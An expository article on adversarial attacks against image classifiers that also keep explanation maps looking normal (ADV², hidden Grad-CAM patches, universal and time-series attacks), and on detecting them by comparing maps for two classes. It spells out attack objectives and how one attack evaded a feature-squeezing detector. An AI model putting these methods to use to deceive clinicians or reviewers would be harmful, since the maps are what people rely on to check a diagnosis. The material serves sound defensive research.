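# Measuring changes in explanations to detect adversarial attacks and to train robust classifiers

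## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer, and an image altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial input. An explanation map, also called a saliency map, attribution map or interpretation map, is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to the classifier's score for one class. An alteration that changes the classifier's answer usually changes its explanation maps too, so a defender can compare maps to detect tampering, or train a classifier whose maps stay stable when the input changes slightly. How well either method works depends on the type of map, the classes chosen for it and the measure of change.

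### Logits and the margin

For an input image $x$, the network computes a raw score for each class $c$, called the logit $f_c(x)$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A final softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which preserves the order of the classes.

The margin is the logit of the original class $y$ minus the logit of another class $y'$, on the clean (unaltered) image:

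$$f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)$$

If a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the margin over "dog" is 3. With only these two classes, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 95%. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to eliminate that margin by lowering the cat logit, raising the dog logit, or both.

### Perturbations and projected gradient descent

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and submits $x' = x + \delta$. To keep the change hard to see, the usual rule limits how far any single pixel may move:

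$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a training budget of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

An attacker can use the same perturbation budget to target the prediction, the explanation or both. A prediction-only attack changes the predicted class without regard to the explanation. An explanation-only attack changes the explanation map but keeps the predicted class the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced this kind of attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). A joint attack changes the class and also controls the map, usually to keep it looking normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning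 under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated such attacks.

The standard tool for finding such perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a prediction-only attack, PGD works on the classification loss, a number that grows as the network's probability for the correct class falls. The attacker needs access to the network's parameters in order to compute the gradient of this loss, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

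$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Each pixel moves by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the budget's edge. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three upward steps. A fourth step would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. An attacker with a particular target class runs the same loop but moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for that class.

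PGD can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated worse cases could exist. Because an attack can miss harmful perturbations, adversarial accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget) is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst possible perturbation within that budget.

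### Adversarial training and TRADES

The same search can serve the defender. Adversarial training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that make the loss small even on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The training program runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. On CIFAR-10, the network Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 46% accurate against the strongest attack they tested.

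*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, which instead minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty weighted by $1/\lambda$. The penalty measures the largest difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and any perturbed version within the budget. A heavier penalty lowers accuracy on clean images. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased adversarial accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

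### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, applies to convolutional networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces $K$ feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of $u$ cells (14 by 14 in several of their networks) that records how strongly some learned visual pattern is present at each position. The network averages each feature map over the grid and then computes every logit as a weighted sum of the averages. With $A_{k,i}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in cell $i$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$, the logit is

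$$f_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c\,\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} A_{k,i}$$

The CAM for class $c$ keeps the cells apart instead of adding them up:

$$[I_{\mathrm{CAM}}(x,c)]_i = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c A_{k,i}$$

Summing this over all cells and swapping the order of the two sums gives back the formula for the logit, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{u} [I_{\mathrm{CAM}}(x,c)]_i = f_c(x)$$

The equality holds only if the final layer adds no constant, called the bias, to the logit. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to classification.

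For example, a network might have two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, with weights of 2 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". If the top left cells of the two feature maps are 8 and 0, the top left cell of the cat map is (2 × 8 − 1 × 0) / 4 = 4. The other cells are calculated the same way.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for "cat" | CAM for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
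| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

The averages of the two feature maps are 4 and 3, so the cat logit is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 and the dog logit is −4 + 2 × 3 = 2. These match the sums of the two CAMs. The evidence for "cat" is at the top left and the evidence for "dog" is at the bottom right. Both CAMs use the same feature maps and differ only in the weights, so a perturbation that alters the feature maps will generally alter both CAMs.

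### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Many networks do not end in an average and a single weighted sum, and for them the weights $w_k^c$ do not exist. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, puts gradients in their place. It measures how strongly the logit responds to each cell of a feature map, averages the response over the grid, and uses the average as the weight:

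$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_{k,i}}, \qquad [I_{\mathrm{GradCAM}}(x,c)]_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k^c A_{k,i}\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to the map to show only the evidence in favour of a class. Negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and the maps located objects less well without ReLU.

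Integrated gradients (IG) gives a score to each pixel of the input, where CAM and Grad-CAM score the cells of a coarse grid. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $a$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually a black image, and fade it in a straight line into the actual image. Each pixel's score is its total change along the way times the average gradient that the logit had with respect to it:

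$$[I_{\mathrm{IG}}(x,c)]_i = (x_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(a + t(x-a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

IG averages gradients along a path because the gradient at the final image alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function with one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to the input, even though the input caused it. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is ½, so IG assigns the input 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path. Each point needs its own gradient computation, so IG requires much more computation than CAM.

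### Completeness

An explanation method is complete if the entries of a class's explanation map add up to that class's logit, or to a fixed increasing function of it. Completeness does not make a map correct, because a method that put the whole logit into the top left corner of every map would also be complete. It is useful for detecting attacks because any change in the logit must also change the map. For example, if the entries add up to the logit itself and a perturbation lowers the logit by 3, the absolute changes in the entries must total at least 3.

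CAM satisfies completeness in its raw form. Software that displays CAMs often clips or rescales them first, and *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) counts CAM as violating the property because it compares the processed map with the class probability, not the raw map with the logit. The completeness sum also runs over grid cells, not pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that CAM and its variants score an intermediate layer and then stretch the result to the size of the image. Stretching multiplies the number of entries, so anyone who relies on completeness should add up the map before stretching it.

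IG satisfies completeness relative to its baseline:

$$\sum_i [I_{\mathrm{IG}}(x,c)]_i = f_c(x) - f_c(a)$$

If the black image's logit is near zero, the sum is close to the input's logit. The baseline matters less when comparing the maps of a clean and a perturbed image for the same class, because $f_c(a)$ appears in both sums and cancels in their difference.

Grad-CAM does not always satisfy completeness. For the network in the table, Grad-CAM without clipping gives the CAMs shown there. Clipping changes the −2 in the cat map to 0, which raises the map's sum from 5 to 7. It also changes the −2 and −1 in the dog map to 0, which raises that map's sum from 2 to 5. The sums now differ by 2, although the margin is 3.

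The problem remains for other networks even without the clipping. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes this to averaging the gradients over the grid. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, whose values are 2 and 0, and its logit equals the value of the first cell, so the logit is 2. The gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5, so the Grad-CAM entries are 1 and 0, which add up to half the logit.

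### Measuring the difference between two maps

Papers on this subject use five main measures to compare the map of a clean image with the map of its perturbed version. The last two columns of the table compare the cat map above (entries 4, 2, 1 and −2) with a copy with every entry halved.

| Measure | What it computes | Cat map against its half-size copy | Ignores overall scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
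| ℓ1 distance | Sum of the absolute differences between entries | 4.5 | No |
| ℓ2 distance | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 2.5 | No |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the maps, taken as vectors | 1 (same direction) | Yes |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k highest entries that the maps have in common | 1 (full overlap) | Yes |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Agreement on which of two entries is larger, over all pairs | 1 (same order) | Yes |

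For maps $m$ and $m'$ with $d$ entries each, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sgn}(m_i - m_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(m'_i - m'_j)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Some papers, including *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), describe it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. Without ties, a proportion of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

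Measures that ignore scale can fail to detect a successful attack. Suppose a perturbation halves every entry of the cat map and multiplies every entry of the dog map by 1.5. By completeness, the cat logit falls from 5 to 2.5 and the dog logit rises from 2 to 3, so the classifier now predicts "dog". Cosine similarity, top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation still show perfect agreement for both classes. But the ℓ1 distance is 4.5 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the two-class discrepancy, which is the average of the ℓ1 distances for the original and target classes, is 4.25.

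The ℓ1 distance between two explanation maps is not a reliable measure of whether they highlight the same parts of the image. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) shows three perturbed maps that are at the same ℓ1 distance from the original but have widely different rank correlations with it. In these examples, cosine similarity follows the rank correlation. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each map by the sum of its entries to remove differences in scale, so an attack counted only if it changed the relative importance of pixels.

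Ghorbani and colleagues used top-k overlap together with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the positions of entries in the two rankings. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues replaced Spearman's correlation with Kendall's after finding, on photographs of traffic signs and flowers, that Spearman's was often high for maps that looked different. Kendall's correlation is not differentiable, so a training method cannot optimise it directly and has to use a substitute such as the ℓ1 distance or cosine similarity.

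## Attacks that change the prediction and keep the explanation

Comparing explanation maps can expose an attack only if the attack changes the map. A prediction-only attack usually changes it, because the attacker doesn't try to preserve it. A joint attack can cause an image to be misclassified while keeping its map close to that of the clean image.

### Explanation-only and joint attacks

Explanation-only attacks, which change the map and keep the predicted class, work because a map can change sharply where the logit barely moves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a geometric reason, credited to Dombrowski and colleagues (2019). In a network built from ReLU functions, the logit is a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges, so the gradient is constant within each piece and can jump between pieces. For example, if a logit equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3x - 2$ beyond it, moving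 the input from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the logit only from 0.99 to 1.03 but triples the gradient. Completeness does not rule out such attacks, because the scores can move from some pixels to others while their sum stays the same.

*eXIAA* (2025) presents an explanation-only attack that does not need the classifier's parameters and uses images from the classifier's second-choice class. It was more effective against a transformer than against a convolutional network. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the idea to models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

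The joint attack matters most where a person looks at the map before acting on the prediction. A doctor may accept a diagnosis of a skin lesion because the map highlights the lesion, and would have reason to doubt it if the map highlighted healthy skin. A joint attack gives the doctor a wrong diagnosis with the lesion still highlighted. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) suggests insurance fraud as a motive, since someone could alter medical records to justify a charge. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who alters an electrocardiogram (ECG) so that the classifier gives a chosen diagnosis and the explainer highlights a convincing but false physiological reason for it.

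### The ADV² attack

Zhang and colleagues called the joint attack in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* ADV². The attacker chooses a target class $y'$ and a target map $m_t$, then looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ -\log p_{y'}(x') + \lambda\,\|I(x',y') - m_t\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $p_{y'}(x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target class, and $I(x',y')$ is the explanation map for that class. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The second falls as the map approaches the attacker's target map $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\lambda = 0$, the attack has the same objective as an ordinary targeted PGD attack. To make the explanation look normal, the attacker uses the clean image's map as $m_t$. The attack assumes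 full access to the classifier and the explainer.

Zhang and colleagues attacked one explainer from each of four families:

- Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the size of the gradient of the class probability.
- CAM reads the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
- RTS trains a second network to predict the map in a single pass.
- MASK searches for a small part of the image that lowers the class probability when noise replaces it.

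Their main test attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The perturbation budget was 0.031, and the target classes were random. In the table, the map difference is the average absolute difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the figure for ResNet-50 first, then DenseNet-169.

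| Explainer | ADV² success rate | Map difference under PGD | Map difference under ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |

The classifiers gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98, so controlling the map barely reduced their confidence. Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the highlighted regions by dividing the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. This overlap exceeded 0.5 for every explainer and 0.9 for RTS. They counted a map as plausible if its overlap exceeded 0.5, a threshold that comes from object detection and not from tests of what people notice.

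They repeated the attack on a classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven diseases and won a competition in 2018. The overlap with the clean maps was above 0.62 for all four explainers.

ADV² could also evade feature squeezing, a detector that does not use maps. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image and for a simplified copy, such as a smoothed one. With local smoothing, it detected about 99% of the ADV² images aimed at MASK or RTS. Zhang and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that rewards agreement between the two predictions. Detection fell to 16.5% for the images aimed at MASK and 3.4% for those aimed at RTS, and the maps stayed almost as close to the clean ones as before.

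### Which two maps ADV² compares

An explainer normally shows the map for whichever class the classifier predicts. For the clean image that is the original class $y$, and for the perturbed image it is the target class $y'$. The map differences in the table therefore measure the distance between

$$I(x', y') \quad\text{and}\quad I(x, y)$$

These two maps belong to different images and different classes, whereas a one-class discrepancy compares the maps of the two images for the same class. ADV² can bring its own distance close to zero while both one-class discrepancies remain large.

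In the small cat-and-dog network from the CAM example, the clean cat map is (4, 2, 1, −2) and the clean dog map is (−2, −1, 1, 4). A perturbation that swapped the contents of the two feature maps would make the dog map (4, 2, 1, −2) and the cat map (−2, −1, 1, 4). The dog logit would then be 5 and the cat logit 2, so the classifier would predict "dog" and display the same map it originally displayed for "cat". The distance that ADV² minimises would be zero, and a person who saw only the map for the predicted class would notice no change in it. But the cat and dog maps would each have moved by an ℓ1 distance of 15 from their clean versions.

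### The prediction-interpretation gap

An attacker can change the prediction and keep the map, although these aims seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a prediction-interpretation gap, meaning that the explainer describes only part of what the classifier computes, so an attacker can manipulate the prediction and the map separately.

To test this, they gave ADV² target maps unrelated to the image. One experiment used a rectangle or circle at a random angle and position. The attack on ResNet-50 still reached the chosen class in at least 99% of cases. For CAM, the map differed from the random shape by 0.04 per pixel and from the clean map by 0.50. In another experiment, the attacker chose one class for the prediction and copied the target map from an image of a different class. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases for all four explainers. The displayed map evidently does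 little to restrict which class an attacker can obtain.

Zhang and colleagues explained the gap more tentatively. Each explainer draws on one aspect of the classifier. CAM, for example, uses internal features, while MASK uses only the relation between input and output. An attacker then has to make only that one aspect look normal. In support, they found that images built to fool one explainer rarely fooled another. Images aimed at gradient saliency changed the CAM map by 0.24, slightly more than the 0.22 under PGD. Some attacks did partly transfer, however: images aimed at CAM changed the RTS map by 0.13, against 0.22 under PGD. Poor transfer could also mean only that the attack had adapted closely to the explainer it targeted. Based on the result, they suggested checking several explainers together, and they also tried retraining an explainer on ADV² images.

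Gradient saliency resisted the attack best, judged by the overlap of highlighted regions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's own reliance on gradients: it is hard to use them to change the prediction and keep them intact at the same time. For integrated gradients they proved a related bound. Take a classifier with two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the positive class, and compute the IG map $\Delta m$ of the perturbed image with the clean image as its baseline. By completeness, the entries of this map add up to the change in $p$, and a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its terms:

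$$p(x') - p(x) = \sum_i \Delta m_i \le \|\Delta m\|_1$$

A large change in the prediction therefore requires a map of at least that total size. Zhang and colleagues use $\Delta m$ as a stand-in for the difference between the two images' ordinary IG maps, and they acknowledge that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack. The probability can rise by at most 1, which averages only 0.00002 per pixel when spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The bound also applies only to the output for the positive class, before and after the attack. It places no limit on the distance between maps for two different classes, which ADV² minimises.

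An explanation map can look familiar after an attack and still describe the classifier correctly. In the cat-and-dog example, the perturbed dog map is a correct CAM: its entries add up to the dog logit, and the evidence for "dog" is in the top left cell. To show that an explainer is wrong, an experiment has to set the true cause of the prediction in advance.

### A patch hidden from Grad-CAM

Subramanya and colleagues confined the attacker to a patch in one corner of the image. The attacker could change the pixels in the patch without any perturbation budget but could not change any others. The patch was 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 8.2% of the area. If the prediction changes, the patch must have caused it, so a reliable map for the new class should highlight the patch.

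Attackers ordinarily train an adversarial patch to minimise the classification loss for the target class. Subramanya and colleagues added a second term to this loss, the amount of the target class's Grad-CAM map that falls inside the patch. They scaled every map to sum to 1, so this amount is a fraction of the whole map. They call it the energy ratio. A uniform map would have an energy ratio of 8.2%.

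| Classifier | Target class reached, ordinary patch | Energy ratio | Target class reached, hidden patch | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG19 figures come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the others from 5,000. Hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points on VGG19 and by much less on the other two networks. On GAIN, a network trained with extra supervision to produce better Grad-CAM maps, the success rate stayed near 94% while the energy ratio fell from 37.9% to 3.2%.

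An unusually empty corner of the map might reveal the patch, so Subramanya and colleagues made a second version that shifted the Grad-CAM map towards a neighbouring corner, which made the map more even. With this version, the classifier predicted the target class in 83.5% of cases, and 15% of the map was inside the patch.

The hidden patches also partly evaded another explainer, Occluding Patch, which slides a small black box over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. On GAIN, the hidden patch accounted for 31.6% of this map, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary patch. That is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area, so a careful observer might find it.

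These results are stronger evidence against Grad-CAM than the ADV² results are against CAM, because we know where in the image the cause is. However, each cell of a deep feature map depends on a wide area of the image, so a cell outside the corner can contain evidence from the patch. Grad-CAM may then locate the decisive features correctly and still mislead a person about which pixels to inspect.

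Subramanya and colleagues also tested a version without a patch that could change every pixel by up to 8/255. They compared Grad-CAM maps for the original class, using an overlap score that equals 1 when two maps are identical. Overlap with the clean map was 0.64 under this attack and 0.77 under PGD, an ordinary attack, so this attack changed the map more.

### One perturbation for many images

ADV² computes a new perturbation for every image. Later attacks compute one in advance and add it to images the attacker has not seen.

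*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) introduced SingleADV, which is meant to make a classifier assign all images of one class to a chosen target class, for example dogs to "goose", and to leave other classes alone so that the attack attracts less attention. Across four convolutional networks and three explainers, it succeeded on 74% of images on average. The overlap between the regions highlighted for attacked and clean images was above 0.6 for CAM and gradient saliency but clearly lower for MASK. The perturbation also caused errors on about a third of the images from other classes. That is fewer than the 41.5% for an earlier attack of this type, but enough for someone monitoring the classifier's accuracy to notice.

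In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) dropped the restriction to one class. They trained a network to generate perturbations that change the predictions for most images of any class while keeping the maps similar. On a set of children's chest X-rays, labelled as normal or as showing pneumonia, the perturbations changed 76% to 85% of predictions. Control over the maps was weaker than in ADV², probably because a single perturbation has to suit thousands of different maps. For CAM on the X-rays, the map difference was 0.21, compared with 0.25 and 0.28 for two universal attacks not designed to preserve the map.

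### Transformers, text and heart signals

The joint attacks on images described so far targeted convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, had a reputation for being harder to fool. In *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) attacked several of them, together with two explainers designed for transformers. Their attack, AdViT, is designed, like ADV², to change the prediction while preserving the explanation. It succeeded on 100% of images, with up to 98% confidence in the wrong class. It also succeeded on 100% when the attacker could only query the classifier and had to develop the perturbation on a substitute model, with confidence of up to 76%. In both settings, the explanation maps stayed close to those of the clean images.

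Researchers have also extended joint attacks from images to text. *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven text classifiers and three explainers by changing an average of two characters per text.

Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers of time series, including ECGs, with TSEF, which alters a few short stretches of the signal instead of every point. They scored how well the explainer's map agreed with a reference map of the relevant stretch, where 1 is perfect agreement. On an artificial dataset, TSEF and PGD both reached the target class in about 85% of cases, but agreement was 0.85 under TSEF and 0.26 under PGD. A version of ADV² adapted to time series reached the target class in 80% of cases, with agreement of 0.62.

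On the ECGs, with the same explainer, TSEF reached the target class in 95% of cases, with agreement of 0.71. PGD succeeded about as often, with agreement of 0.64. Random noise, which seldom changed the prediction, also gave agreement of 0.64. On these ECGs, even an attacker who ignored the explanation would therefore have left a clinician little sign of tampering in the map.

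## Comparing explanations for two classes

ADV² can keep the displayed map the same, but comparing the clean and perturbed images' maps for the same class can still reveal a change. Boopathy and colleagues based a measure on such comparisons and proved that, if the maps satisfy completeness, the measure is at least half the clean image's margin for any successful attack.

### The general discrepancy

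For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the general discrepancy is

$$D(x,x') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\|I(x,c)-I(x',c)\|_p$$

Here $S$ is a set of $|S|$ classes. The norm is ℓ1 when $p = 1$ and ℓ2 when $p = 2$. Each term compares two maps for the same class, and the formula averages the results.

Anyone using the formula has to choose the classes and the norm. If $S$ contains only the original class $y$ or only the target class $y'$, the result is a one-class discrepancy. $S$ can also contain both of these, or every class the network knows. With $S = \{y, y'\}$ and the ℓ1 norm, the formula gives the two-class discrepancy:

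$$D_2(x,x') = \tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)$$

### Why one class is not enough

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied whether attacks mainly lower the original logit or raise the target logit in different parts of an image. They divided each attacked image into regions of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one region at a time, and measured how much the original logit recovered and the target logit fell. If one effect was more than twice the other, they classed the perturbation in that region as mainly suppressing the original class or mainly promoting the target. Otherwise they called it balanced.

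In one example, an attack made a network classify a badger as a computer, and most regions of the perturbation mainly promoted "computer". In the CAMs, the evidence for "badger" weakened where it had been strongest, and the evidence for "computer" grew.

Boopathy and colleagues observed the same pattern when PGD, with a budget of 0.02, made a classifier label a monkey as a fish. They compared the clean and attacked maps for each of the two classes, using CAM, IG and Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM). Kendall's correlation was between 0.39 and 0.55 in all six comparisons, so the attack had changed the maps for both classes. Single images like these don't rule out an attack that changes only one of the two maps, but the proof covers that case.

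### The lower bound

Suppose the classifier predicts $y$ for the clean image and $y'$ for the perturbed one, and suppose that the entries of each map add up to the logit of its class. Then

$$D_2(x,x') \ge \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The proof starts with the target class. By completeness, the change in its logit equals the sum of the changes in its map. A sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its terms, so

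$$f_{y'}(x')-f_{y'}(x) = \sum_i\big([I(x',y')]_i-[I(x,y')]_i\big) \le \|I(x',y')-I(x,y')\|_1$$

The same argument applies to the original class, with the clean image placed first because an attacker gains when this logit falls:

$$f_y(x)-f_y(x') \le \|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1$$

Adding the two inequalities puts $2D_2$ on the right. The four logits on the left can be regrouped by image:

$$\big[f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big] + \big[f_{y'}(x')-f_y(x')\big] \le 2D_2(x,x')$$

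The clean image's bracket is the margin. The perturbed image's bracket is the amount by which the target logit now exceeds the original class's logit, which cannot be negative because the classifier predicts $y'$. Leaving out this second bracket and dividing by 2 gives the bound.

The proof does not depend on the perturbation budget or the method of attack. A larger budget may make it easier to change the prediction, but it does not lower the bound. The bound also implies that if the discrepancy is less than half the margin, the classifier cannot have switched from $y$ to $y'$. Boopathy and colleagues give this as their reason for training a network to keep the discrepancy small.

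Keeping the lead in the inequality strengthens the result, because a confident wrong answer requires a larger change in the maps. If a classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.98, every other class has at most 0.02. The target's lead is then at least ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, which adds more than 1.9 to the minimum discrepancy. The ADV² images reached average probabilities of this size.

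The published proof has a misprint in the line that adds the two inequalities, with $I(x,y)$ in place of $I(x,y')$. The line therefore compares the target class's map after the attack with the original class's map before it. ADV² minimises that distance, and the printed inequality is false in general. For example, suppose the clean logits are 6 and 1, and an attack leaves the original class's map unchanged but turns the target's map into a copy of it with 0.1 added to one entry. The left side is then 5.1 and the printed right side is 0.1. The next line has the correct map, so the theorem is unaffected.

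### A worked example

With clean logits of 6 for the original class and 1 for the target, the margin is 5 and the bound is 2.5. An attacker could leave the original class's map unchanged, keeping its logit at 6, and raise the target logit to 6.1. The one-class discrepancy for the original class would then be 0, so a defender who checked only that class would find no change. But the entries of the target's map would sum to 5.1 more than before, so their absolute changes would total at least 5.1, and the two-class discrepancy would be at least (0 + 5.1)/2 = 2.55. This exceeds the bound by 0.05, which is half the target logit's 0.1 lead over the original.

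Checking only the target class would fail against an attacker who lowers the original class's logit instead of raising the target's. The table compares three ways of giving the target logit the same lead over the original.

| Attack | Logits afterwards (original, target) | Minimum distance, original class | Minimum distance, target class | Minimum two-class discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target | 6 and 6.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 2.55 |
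| Lower the original | 0.9 and 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Do both equally | 3.45 and 3.55 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The attacker can divide the change between the two maps in any proportion but cannot reduce its total.

An attack reaches the minimum only if no changes within a map cancel out, because increases and decreases offset each other in the logit but not in the ℓ1 distance. In the earlier example that halved the cat map and multiplied the dog map by 1.5, the margin was 3 and the lead 0.5, so the minimum was 1.75. The actual discrepancy was 4.25 because both maps had positive and negative entries, whose changes partly cancelled in the logits. Without cancellation, the discrepancy can get arbitrarily close to half the margin as the lead approaches zero, so a higher bound would need further assumptions about the network or the explainer.

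### All classes and the ℓ2 norm

Averaging over all $C$ classes weakens the bound. The distances for the original and target classes still total at least the margin, but the formula divides that total by $C$ instead of 2. The maps for the other classes might not move at all, so the guaranteed minimum is

$$\frac{f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)}{C}$$

For a margin of 5, this is 0.5 with ten classes and 0.005 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In practice the other maps usually change too, since CAMs for all classes use the same feature maps, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Summing the distances instead of averaging them would avoid the dilution, but the sum would include ordinary variation in the maps of the $C - 2$ classes unrelated to the attack.

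The ℓ2 norm weakens the bound in a different way. For a list $v$ of $d$ numbers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|v\|_2 \ge \frac{\|v\|_1}{\sqrt d}$$

The two sides are equal when all the numbers have the same size. In the worked example, suppose the map has 14 by 14 cells, or 196. If the attacker raises a single cell of the target's map by 5.1, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances for that class are both 5.1. If the attacker instead spreads the rise evenly over all 196 cells, each cell rises by 0.026 and the ℓ2 distance falls to 5.1/14, or 0.36, while the ℓ1 distance is still 5.1. An IG map with one score for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 entries, so spreading the change evenly would reduce the ℓ2 distance by a factor of 224.

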